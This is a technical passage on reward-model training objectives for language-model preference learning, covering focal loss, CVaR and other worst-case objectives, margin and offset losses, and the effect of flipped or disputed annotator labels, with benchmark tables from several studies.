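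AdaJudge mainly changes the architecture, adding small refinement layers and combining three ways of summarizing the tokens instead of relying on the last token's hidden state. With Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.1% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response comparisons, and from 63.1% to 66.0% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer. The baselines used the same training objective as AdaJudge, and the ablations changed only the summaries and the refinement layers, so the gains are not evidence for or against the focal term.

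In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared several losses directly by fine-tuning Gemma-2-27B with each one on about 82,000 curated pairs and testing the resulting models on RewardBench. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Focal | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.6 |
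| Focal with penalty | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.4 |

Focal loss gained 0.4 points on Chat-Hard and Reasoning and lost 1.5 on Chat. One would expect this pattern from a loss that gives little weight to easy pairs, but with a single score per loss, gaps this small could be noise. The "penalty" variant, from the developers of the language model InternLM2, replaces (1 - p)^γ with (2(1 - p))^γ on correctly ranked pairs and uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on misranked pairs. With γ = 2, its gradient is largest on pairs that the model ranks correctly by a tiny margin, where it is 2.4 times the Bradley-Terry gradient. On misranked pairs, the two gradients are equal.

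A reward model had chosen the best and worst of five responses for most of the pairs in the dataset, so outright mislabeling was probably rare, which favors a loss that emphasizes hard pairs. But for one safety dataset, the researchers had kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their model already ranked correctly, because including the rest hurt its general accuracy. This removed some of the hard pairs from which focal loss might have learned. About 5,400 training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, although retraining without them raised the Bradley-Terry score to 94.3.

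### Worst-case error ranks models as average error does

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error rate, the share of pairs it misranks. This is the average of the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misranked pair and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues proved that replacing this average with a worst case over a divergence ball leaves the ranking of models unchanged, except that models whose worst-case error has reached 1 are tied. The worst case therefore does not favor models that serve rare pairs well any more than the average does.

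The reason is that the losses have only two values. The adversary moves weight from correctly ranked pairs to misranked ones, and how much it gains depends only on how many misranked pairs there are. For CVaR at level α, each misranked pair gets at most 1/(αn), so the worst-case error is

min(1, error / α).

For a chi-square ball of radius ρ, the worst-case error rate is error + sqrt(2ρ × error × (1 - error)) until the error rate reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ), and 1 above that. Both expressions increase with the error rate until they reach 1.

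Suppose Model C misranks every pair from a hidden group that makes up 10% of the data and no others, while Model D misranks 12% of the pairs in every group. CVaR at 20% gives C a worst-case error of 50% and D one of 60%, so C appears more robust despite failing the hidden group completely. No divergence ball reverses the order. A developer who tunes the radius or the learning rate by worst-case error on held-out pairs would pick the same settings using average error, and Liu and colleagues' experiments with *Just Train Twice* showed that tuning for average accuracy can badly hurt the worst-served group.

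A strict level removes even this ordering. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) notes that when every available model has an error rate above α, the worst-case error is 1 for all of them, so all count as optimal.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that the equivalence does not hold for randomized models. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and no two are wrong on the same example. Each model alone has a CVaR error of 1 at the 10% level. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR error to 0.2, because the prediction for any example is wrong at most a fifth of the time. Averaging the five reward scores instead would produce a single deterministic model, and the equivalence would apply again.

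### How model capacity matters

The equivalence applies when quality is measured by error rate. But training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes many values, so worst-case training can produce a different model. Whether that model ranks pairs differently depends largely on what it can fit.

Hu and colleagues also consider a model that can represent any function and has access to the full training distribution. For losses such as Bradley-Terry and divergences with a differentiable φ, they show that the worst-case objective, like the average loss, has a solution that ranks each pair as most annotators would. The exponential loss illustrates this in the 90/10 example, where it halves the margin without changing its sign.

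A model with limited capacity can't fit every pair well, and the choice of loss affects which pairs it ranks correctly. In the earlier comparison, Model A had losses of 0.30 on common pairs and 1.20 on a rare tenth, while Model B had 0.36 and 0.68. The average loss slightly favored A. If losses are uniform within each kind, the mean of exp(loss) is 1.55 for A and 1.49 for B, so the Kullback-Leibler objective at λ = 1 favors B. B is also more accurate, because its loss on rare pairs is just below 0.693 and so it ranks every pair correctly. A steeper loss can thus improve accuracy when minimizing the average loss leads to errors on rare pairs in exchange for more confidence on common ones.

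Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that for linear models that can fit every training example, any weights that settle at positive values eventually lead to the same classifier as the average loss. The result assumes very long training, and extending it to wide neural networks with this loss requires regularization. It is therefore a greater concern for models that memorize their labels than for reward models trained for one or two epochs.

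Hu and colleagues tested limited models by training linear classifiers on eight public datasets with a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5. They measured the average error and the worst-case error over reweightings of whole classes, then repeated the test on four of the datasets with subcategories of the classes. Compared with average-loss training, worst-case weights on individual examples raised the average error in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.5 points. They lowered the worst-case error over groups in only two comparisons and tied in one. Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers is the cause, and conclude that steeper losses do more harm than good in classification. That conclusion is too broad for neural networks, since CVaR improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When Hu and colleagues let the adversary reweight only whole classes or subcategories,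 the worst-case error over groups fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though the average error usually rose.

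## Margin losses

A margin loss requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a minimum amount, so it also acts on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A steeper loss instead increases the gradient on pairs with high loss. Papers use the word "margin" both for the score difference m and for the required lead, which can be a threshold ρ in a hinge loss or an offset μ inside the Bradley-Terry loss. The hinge loss is a worst-case loss, while a fixed offset shifts weight toward easy pairs.

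### The hinge form is a CVaR

A support vector machine is a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the training points. In *New Support Vector Algorithms*, Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues proposed a version with a parameter ν between 0 and 1 that controls the number of support vectors, the points that determine the boundary.

The method carries over to preference pairs if the score is linear in some features of the prompt and response. Let z_i be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other response, so that m_i = w · z_i for a weight vector w. The learner then minimizes, over w and ρ,

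(1/2)‖w‖² - νρ + (1/n) × sum of (ρ - m_i)+.

The first term penalizes large weights, the second rewards a high threshold, and the third charges each pair for the amount by which it misses the threshold. The last two terms are ν times a CVaR. To see this, put the negative margins -m_i into the CVaR dual in place of the losses:

CVaR at level ν = minimum over η of [ η + (1/(νn)) × sum of (-m_i - η)+ ].

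Substituting η = -ρ into the CVaR formula and multiplying by ν gives -νρ + (1/n) × sum of (ρ - m_i)+. The ν-SVM therefore minimizes the norm penalty plus ν times the CVaR of the negative margins. *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, by Takeda and Sugiyama, connects the ν-SVM to CVaR for ordinary classification. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014) write out the algebra in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*.

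Preference pairs need only the one-class version, because the order of subtraction already gives the label and any constant in the score cancels. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) describes this version as separating the data from the origin. *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) reviews it as a CVaR problem too.

In the running batch, with margins 3, 1.5, 0.5, -0.5 and -2, the CVaR of the negative margins at ν = 0.4 is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, and any ρ between -0.5 and 0.5 attains it. CVaR on the Bradley-Terry loss selects the same two pairs, because the loss falls as the margin rises. The hinge gives the two pairs equal gradients, but under the Bradley-Terry loss the pair with margin -2 gets 59% of the total.

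### How ν limits the pairs inside the margin

A margin error is a pair whose margin is below ρ. Each margin error gets the largest weight the adversary may assign, 1/(νn). The weights sum to one, so at most νn pairs can have that weight, and at most a fraction ν of the pairs are margin errors. Because no weight exceeds 1/(νn), at least νn pairs must have positive weight for the sum to reach one, so at least a fraction ν of the pairs are support vectors. Hofmann and colleagues report both bounds and add that under mild conditions both fractions approach ν in large samples. With ν = 0.1 and 100,000 pairs, at most 10,000 pairs are margin errors and at least 10,000 are support vectors, which determine w.

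If ρ is positive, every misranked pair is a margin error, so the model misranks at most a fraction ν of its training pairs. But the learner can always choose w = 0, which scores all responses alike. Scaling w scales every margin by the same factor, so a nonzero w improves on w = 0 only if the worst fraction ν of pairs has a positive average margin. If every linear model misranks at least a fraction ν of the pairs, this is impossible and the solution is w = 0.

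In the running batch, the margins of the worst two pairs average -1.25 and those of the worst four average -0.125, so w = 0 would do better than these scores at ν = 0.4 or 0.8. A developer whose best model misranks 17% of the pairs needs a ν well above 0.17. Takeda and Sugiyama note that ν cannot take every value between 0 and 1 in the original two-class method either, and that a non-convex extension removes the restriction.

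If the solution is nonzero, the CVaR guarantee means that every hidden subpopulation with a share of at least ν has a positive average margin, although the model may still misrank many of its pairs.

A neural reward model can use the same objective, but it needs a limit on the size of its scores. Otherwise, once the worst fraction has a positive average margin, the model can lower the objective indefinitely by scaling up every score. Large negative margins also strongly influence the solution, so Kanamori and colleagues study a trimmed variant that drops the most negative ones.

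### A fixed offset favors easy pairs

The other kind of margin loss subtracts an offset μ > 0 from the score difference:

loss = log(1 + exp(-(m - μ))).

Its gradient with respect to m is -1/(1 + exp(m - μ)), compared with -1/(1 + exp(m)) for Bradley-Terry. The ratio of the two is

(1 + exp(m)) / (1 + exp(m - μ)).

This ratio is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair and rises to exp(μ) for an easy one. The table shows the running batch with μ = 1.

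| Margin | Bradley-Terry factor | Factor with offset | Ratio | Share, Bradley-Terry | Share, offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.51 | 2% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.378 | 2.07 | 9% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 1.65 | 18% | 22% |
| -0.5 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 1.31 | 29% | 28% |
| -2 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 1.08 | 42% | 33% |

All the gradients grow, but those of the easy pairs grow most proportionally. Because the ratio falls as the loss rises, the offset loss does not meet the definition of a steeper loss, and it is not the worst case over any divergence ball. As μ increases further, every factor approaches 1 and training raises the mean margin, which is an ordinary average. This is the hinge objective at ν = 1 without its norm penalty.

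In the earlier example of a 90% majority and a 10% minority who want opposite answers, an offset of μ = 1 raises the best margin from 2.20 to 3.10 and the minority's Bradley-Terry loss from 2.30 to 3.14. CVaR, the exponential loss and focal loss all lower both.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *APLOT* that an offset makes a reward model concentrate on hard pairs, because pairs with m below μ have a gradient factor above 0.5. But this only compares pairs under the offset loss. The Bradley-Terry loss also has larger gradients on hard pairs than on easy ones, and the ratio between them is larger than with the offset.

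### Offsets that differ between pairs

A developer can change the emphasis by giving each pair its own offset. For example, a batch might contain a doubtful pair with margin 0 and an easy pair with margin 3.

| Offset on doubtful pair | Offset on easy pair | Doubtful pair's factor | Easy pair's factor | Doubtful pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 86% |
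| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.076 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.622 | 0.182 | 77% |

A larger offset on the doubtful pair restores the emphasis that a fixed offset removes, but only to about the Bradley-Terry level. Offsets have little effect on misranked pairs. At a margin of -2, the Bradley-Terry factor is already 0.881 and cannot exceed 1, so an offset can increase it by at most 13.5%. Exponential weights, by contrast, can make such a pair's gradient many times larger.

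APLOT gives doubtful pairs larger offsets. Li and colleagues want a large offset where the two responses are similar and the model scores them about equally. For every combination of a preferred response i and a rejected response j in the batch, they compute a cost

C_ij = 0.5 × similarity_ij + 0.5 × sigmoid(score_j - score_i),

where the similarity compares the model's hidden states for the two responses. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, then pairs up the preferred and rejected responses. The offset for pair i is the cost of its matches.

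This procedure only partly achieves its purpose. The matching minimizes cost, so it tends to avoid pairing similar responses, including the two responses to the same prompt. If those two have a cost of 0.7 and every other combination has a cost of 0.4, the entropy setting of 0.1 gives the pair's own rejected response only 5% as much weight as an unrelated one. The offset is then a poor measure of how similar the pair's own responses are. It still rises when the preferred response scores low, which also happens in many mislabeled pairs.

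The size of the offsets is also unclear. Li and colleagues define the mass of each response as 1/N in a batch of N pairs. With their batch of 128, that definition caps the offsets at 1/128, or about 0.008, which makes the loss nearly the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. If the matches of each preferred response summed to 1 instead, the cap would be 1.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, shift the weight the other way. They regard a small score gap as a sign of an ambiguous or noisy label, so they give pairs with large gaps larger offsets. Their method chooses the offsets μ_i that minimize the loss on the batch plus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the normalized offsets and equal ones. If the mean offset stays at μ̄, setting the derivatives to zero gives

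μ_i proportional to exp(-(μ̄/τ) × sigmoid(μ_i - m_i)).

These offsets are exponential weights with the sign reversed, because the optimizer chooses them to lower the loss, whereas an adversary would raise it. The largest offset is at most exp(μ̄/τ) times the smallest.

Sun and colleagues also link their method to label smoothing, which mixes the loss for the recorded label with a small share ε of the loss for the reversed label. They set the smoothed loss equal to their own, which gives a negative ε for a correctly ranked pair whose offset is below average. Matching the gradients instead gives the connection they describe. At a margin of 0, lowering the offset from 1 to 0.5 reduces the gradient as much as label smoothing with an ε of about 0.07.

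*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gets its offsets from extra annotation. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says which shows the stronger preference. The model's current margin on the weaker pair then becomes the offset for the stronger one. No gradient flows through this offset, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by misranking the weaker pair. To keep training stable, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues limit the offset to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

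Only the stronger pair in each comparison gets a gradient, so the effect on doubtful pairs depends on how the developer chooses the comparisons. With random comparisons, a pair whose preference is stronger than a fraction u of the others is the stronger one with probability u. The weakest tenth of pairs then gets about a tenth of its ordinary weight, and the strongest tenth gets 1.9 times its ordinary weight. Iterative sampling instead compares every pair with the same number of weaker ones, so weak preferences appear as often as strong ones.

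### Results for pair-specific offsets

Li and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH | MT Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Fixed offset of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 74.1 |

APLOT's gains are large, but the two baselines come from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gains. On RewardBench, most of the gain is in Safety, which rose from 59.9 to 80.8. Reasoning reached 72.2, no better than the 72.7 with a fixed offset.

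APLOT compares less favorably on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Trained with APLOT on the Skywork preference data, this model scored 92.1 on RewardBench, while the Skywork team's own reward model of the same size scored 92.5. Further training the Skywork model with APLOT raised its score to 94.4.

Li and colleagues also added 20% label noise to 20,000 Skywork pairs. Average accuracy on three tests was 72.4% for Bradley-Terry, 74.0% for a fixed offset and 76.2% for APLOT. Just over three quarters of APLOT's gain over Bradley-Terry came from the HHH test. The HHH scores are consistent with a test set of about 192 pairs, so the 8.9-point increase amounts to about 17 pairs. Extra weight on doubtful pairs did no visible harm, perhaps because offsets barely change the gradients of pairs that the model misranks.

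Sun and colleagues tested their offsets on SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed offset and no reference model. They took the best and worst of five responses per prompt, as scored by ArmoRM. The table gives the average of three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Base model | SimPO | SimPO with dynamic offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.1 | 47.1 |
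| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.2 | 46.0 |

The gains are consistent across models, but there is less evidence that they come from resistance to noise. When Sun and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels for Mistral, the average fell to 23.1 for SimPO and 24.7 with dynamic offsets. The dynamic version still scored higher, but it lost 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for SimPO. One reason may be that a positive offset can't reduce a misranked pair's gradient below its Bradley-Terry value, so the flipped pairs still influence training.

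Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on UltraFeedback. Their method is meant for human annotators, but here they derived the comparisons from the dataset's scores. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, accuracy on RewardBench, and the win rate against standard DPO according to a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Held-out accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate |
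|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | |
| Fixed offset of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| Offset equal to the score gap | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Iterative comparisons | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| Random comparisons | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |

Iterative sampling had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. It got more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones. On RewardBench, its Reasoning score fell from 75.9 to 69.8. Random sampling, which gives little weight to doubtful pairs, left held-out accuracy unchanged but produced better responses. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.2%, compared with 11.7% for standard DPO and 12.3% for iterative sampling.

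In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons for 5,000 preferences. Random sampling again won 62.2% of comparisons against standard DPO, with almost no change in accuracy. Both versions train on twice as many examples as there are preferences, so extra updates may explain some of the gains.

A developer can multiply the loss instead of shifting the margin, and this does change the weight of misranked pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) sets the multiplier for each pair from a reward model's estimated margin. In experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, multiplying by the score gap gave about the same held-out accuracy as using it as an offset (72.1%), but a lower win rate (53.7%).

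### A worst case over rejected responses

Some datasets have many rejected responses for each prompt. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, developed hard preference sampling for this setting. If m_j is the margin between the preferred response and rejected response j, the loss for a prompt with N rejected responses is

log(1 + N × sum of q_j exp(-m_j)), with q_j proportional to exp(γ s_j).

s_j is the score that a separate, fixed reward model gives to response j. The weights q are exponential weights with temperature 1/γ, computed from the scores of the rejected responses instead of the losses. With N = 1, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss.

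If the margins over three rejected responses are 0.5, 2 and 3, and the fixed reward model agrees with the policy's scores, the loss is 0.58 with equal weights (γ = 0) and 0.91 at γ = 1. It approaches 1.04 as γ grows.

Zou and colleagues prove that as γ goes to infinity, the loss converges to the worst case over all distributions on the rejected responses, which puts all the weight on the one with the highest score. The theorem needs the condition that the reward model and the policy rank the same rejected response highest, because q follows the fixed reward model while the worst case depends on the policy's scores.

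A further theorem is that, for large N, the model that minimizes the worst case also maximizes the smallest margin over the rejected responses. This is because the 1 inside the logarithm becomes negligible, so the worst-case loss is approximately log N minus the smallest margin. Within a prompt, the negative of the smallest margin is the CVaR of the negative margins at level 1/N. Across prompts the loss is still an ordinary average, so a rare kind of prompt or annotator gets no extra weight.

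To save computation, the method draws a single rejected response per prompt with probability q_j. If the factor N stays in the loss, the loss on a pair with a hard rejected response is log(1 + exp(-(m_j - log N))), which subtracts a fixed offset of log N from m_j. With 100 rejected responses, the offset is 4.6. In the experiments, γ rose from -5 to 5 during training, so the early pairs used the easiest rejected responses. Training took 64 hours, compared with 63 for ordinary pairs and 168 for a loss that ranks all the responses.

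Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, after generating 100 more responses per prompt and scoring them with a Skywork reward model. On HH-RLHF, the DPO version of their method raised the average margin from 0.35 to 2.72, but the quality score from a separate reward model barely changed (0.431 against 0.430). They took the larger margin as a sign of fewer harmful responses, although a loss with a large offset should widen margins anyway. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin rose only slightly, from -5.44 to -5.36.

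Direct comparisons of the responses are better evidence. On HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, preferred the responses from hard preference sampling in 59% of comparisons and those from standard DPO in 14%, with the rest tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 56% and 11%. In a study with 20 human raters and 30 prompts, hard preference sampling had an average quality rating of 3.93 on a five-point scale, and standard DPO had 3.82.

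## Mislabeled and disputed pairs in the worst-case tail

A wrong label produces a high loss whenever the model is right about the pair, so mislabeled pairs accumulate in the worst-case tail as the model improves.

### How flipped labels fill the tail

Suppose a fraction ε of the training pairs have reversed labels and the model ranks every clean pair correctly with a margin of 2. The clean pairs then have a loss of 0.13, and the flipped pairs, with a margin of -2, have a loss of 2.13. CVaR at level α puts its weight on the fraction α of pairs with the highest loss, so flipped pairs make up a share ε/α of the tail, or all of it if ε is at least α. With 10% flips, half the weight goes to wrong labels at α = 20% and all of it at α = 10%, the level that guarantees protection for a 10% subpopulation.

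The flipped pairs also have the largest gradients. In this example they make up a tenth of the data but contribute 45% of the summed gradient factors under the average loss and 88% under CVaR at 20%.

Divergence-ball objectives give the flipped pairs more weight than CVaR does. If each objective is set to protect every subpopulation of 20% or more, the flipped pairs get 50% of the weight under CVaR, 70% under chi-square, 86% under Kullback-Leibler and 90% under total variation.

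Flipped pairs are a problem even in small batches. If 10% of pairs are flipped, about four out of five batches of 16 contain at least one. A model that trains on only the hardest pair in each batch would then mostly follow wrong labels. This may have contributed to the collapse of Mandal and colleagues' reward models at large radii.

### What one disputed comparison teaches

Suppose many annotators judge the same comparison. A fraction 1 - ε prefers response A, and a smaller fraction ε prefers response B. Let m be the model's margin in favor of A. When m is positive, the labels for B have the higher loss, so for α above ε, CVaR raises their weight from ε to ε/α:

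CVaR = (ε/α) log(1 + exp(m)) + (1 - ε/α) log(1 + exp(-m)).

This is the average Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison on which a fraction ε/α of annotators prefers B. The best margin is the corresponding log-odds,

m = log((α - ε)/ε), if α > 2ε.

At α = 2ε, half the labels in the tail favor each response, and the best margin is zero. For any smaller α, a positive margin puts mostly B labels in the tail and a negative margin puts mostly A labels there, so the best margin is still zero and the model learns no preference, even if 90% of annotators agree.

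With ε = 0.1, the Bradley-Terry margin is log 9, or 2.20. CVaR lowers it to 1.39 at α = 0.5, 0.69 at α = 0.3 and 0 at α = 0.2.

The divergence balls work the same way with a different effective fraction. For total variation, the fraction is ε + r, so the margin is 0.85 at a radius of 0.2 and zero at 0.4. For chi-square, the fraction is ε + sqrt(2ρε(1 - ε)), so the margin is 1.18 at a radius of 0.1 and zero at radii of about 0.89 or more.

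Exponential weights with a fixed temperature shrink the margin without erasing it. Setting the derivative of the mean of exp(loss/λ) to zero gives

m = λ/(1 + λ) × log((1 - ε)/ε).

At λ = 1 the margin is half the log-odds, or 1.10, which matches the earlier result for the exponential loss. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.20.

Under CVaR, all comparisons in a dataset share one threshold η. If η is below 0.693, each comparison's margin is the smaller of its ordinary log-odds and the margin at which the loss on the majority label falls to η. With η = 0.3, a comparison with a 90/10 split is capped at 1.05, while one with a 60/40 split still reaches its full log-odds of 0.41.

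Close comparisons also lose their margins when they fill the tail. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on 30% of the comparisons and the model ranks the rest confidently and correctly. The minority's labels are then 12% of all the data. At α = 20%, they would make up 60% of the tail if the model gave the majority's choice any positive margin, so the model learns no preference on these comparisons.

### A minority and random errors can produce the same data

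None of these derivations used the reason for the reversed labels. Three different groups of annotators could all produce the 90/10 split:

| Annotators | Labels for A | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always prefer A, 10% always prefer B | 90% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| All prefer A but misclick 10% of the time | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
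| 80% always prefer A, 20% have no preference and guess | 90% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

If each annotator judges the comparison once and the dataset doesn't record who they are, the three groups produce data with the same distribution. Any loss computed from the pairs then has the same expected value in all three cases, for every model, so changing the loss cannot distinguish a 10% minority from 10% misclicks.

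Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference, which here is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8. The variance between annotators' own average preferences could be anything from 0 to 0.36, and the share of responses without a preference could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Any test that uses anonymous labels to distinguish two such explanations is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

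Asking the same annotator twice resolves part of the ambiguity. The rate at which two annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer, equals half the variance between annotators. In the table, this gap is 18 points for the true minority, 0 for the misclicks and 8 for the guessers. Letting annotators abstain directly measures the share who have no preference.

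Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 anonymous labels for each comparison, plus up to 64 repeated and 64 abstention-enabled ones. Preference datasets rarely have that many labels per pair, but the gap between the two disagreement rates can be averaged over many comparisons. A few repeated labels on each would therefore be enough to estimate how much of the disagreement in a whole dataset is persistent. The method assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment. An annotator who remembers an arbitrary first answer and repeats it will appear to have a firm opinion.

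In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for annotators of several types, each with its own reward function. Anonymous preferences don't determine the average reward across types, and no method that minimizes an average loss over anonymous pairs can recover how much the rewards vary between annotators. They find that a little annotator information helps. If each pair comes with a second one labeled by the same person, a developer can make a first-order correction to DPO.

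These results concern disagreement that nothing in the input explains. A model with enough capacity can learn a minority's reversed preferences if they appear only on certain prompts, but random flips have no pattern to learn. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) relies on a similar difference, arguing that minority examples have consistently high losses, whereas mislabeled ones have erratic losses and rarely stay in the tail from one epoch to the next. In its test on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, giving extra weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving it to random ones or not reweighting at all, even when 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong.

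The argument is weaker for preference pairs. Once a model ranks clean pairs well, a flipped pair has a high loss at every epoch until the model memorizes it. Training for only one or two epochs also provides little loss history for distinguishing an erratic loss from a persistent one.

### Accuracy hides flipped labels

A reward model's accuracy can be a poor indicator of how many training labels are wrong. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* on the HH-RLHF dataset, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B, with the Bradley-Terry loss. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where the model was guessing. The mean margin shrank much faster, halving at 16.3% flips for DeBERTa and at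 32.6% for Gemma.

If annotators choose response A with probability p, flipping a random fraction s of the labels changes the probability that a label favors A to p + s(1 - 2p). This is closer to 1/2 but on the same side as long as s is below 1/2. An ideal model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would therefore keep its ranking but have smaller margins. The margin halves at s = 25% for nearly even comparisons and at about 19% for a 90/10 comparison.

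In practice the rankings changed, because the models learned from limited data. DeBERTa reversed its prediction on 11% of the test pairs when 10% of labels were flipped, and on 20% when 30% were flipped. Many of these reversals must have canceled out in the accuracy figure. The HH-RLHF test labels are also noisy, which makes errors harder to see. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with the model trained on unaltered labels. The gain from this selection shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%, although every model trained on flipped labels gave its own choices higher scores as the number of responses grew.

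In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B still scored 75.7% on RewardBench after training on data in which half the labels were random, compared with 53.2% when all the labels were random. Its accuracy fell more on the difficult chat and reasoning comparisons than on safety.

Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the pairs in HH-RLHF are already mislabeled, based on the 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators. That seems low, because if both sides made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would require an error rate of about 24%. Some of the disagreement must come from comparisons without a clear answer, but by the arithmetic above, CVaR at any level below 48% would learn nothing from comparisons with a 24% error rate.

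Annotators may not notice errors in their recorded choices. Wu asked 50 people on the survey platform Prolific to judge pairs from HH-RLHF and justify some of their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. The 9% suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly, but it doesn't estimate how often labels are wrong, because the swaps were artificial.

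Wu's last test flipped the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while flipping the large-margin pairs left most of it intact. This is surprising because reversing a near-tie should barely change what an ideal model learns. Wu's explanation is that close comparisons supply most of the learning signal. If the result holds up, remedies that target extreme losses could miss the most harmful flips. A flipped pair whose clean margin was 0.2 has a loss of only 0.80, which is too low to reach the far end of the tail.

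### Worst-case training with errors removed and added

Wu's experiments used the average loss. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested how outliers affect worst-case training. They trained a two-layer neural network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. On the original data, CVaR and chi-square training had lower test accuracy than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated between epochs even though the training loss fell steadily.

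The researchers then trained a model on the average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and retrained from scratch. They did this five times, which removed 1,000 examples. Both worst-case methods became accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training lost a little accuracy, while the worst-case methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

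Flipping labels gives stronger evidence than removing rows, because it introduced known errors. Removing rows doesn't show that their original labels were wrong. Reoffending is hard to predict, and every method in the study stays near 69% accuracy. The rows with the highest losses therefore probably describe people whose outcomes were unlikely, which makes these rows more like disputed pairs than misclicks.

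*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* includes a comparison on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with four ranked responses per prompt. The experiment corrupted the training rankings in two ways. A near-tie error swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest scores. A top-rank error moves a lower-ranked response to first place. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B ranked clean held-out responses, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

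| Training rankings | Standard DPO | Total variation, radius 0.1 | Exponential weights, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| Near-tie errors in 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| Top-rank errors in 100% | 0.039 | -0.056 | -0.016 |

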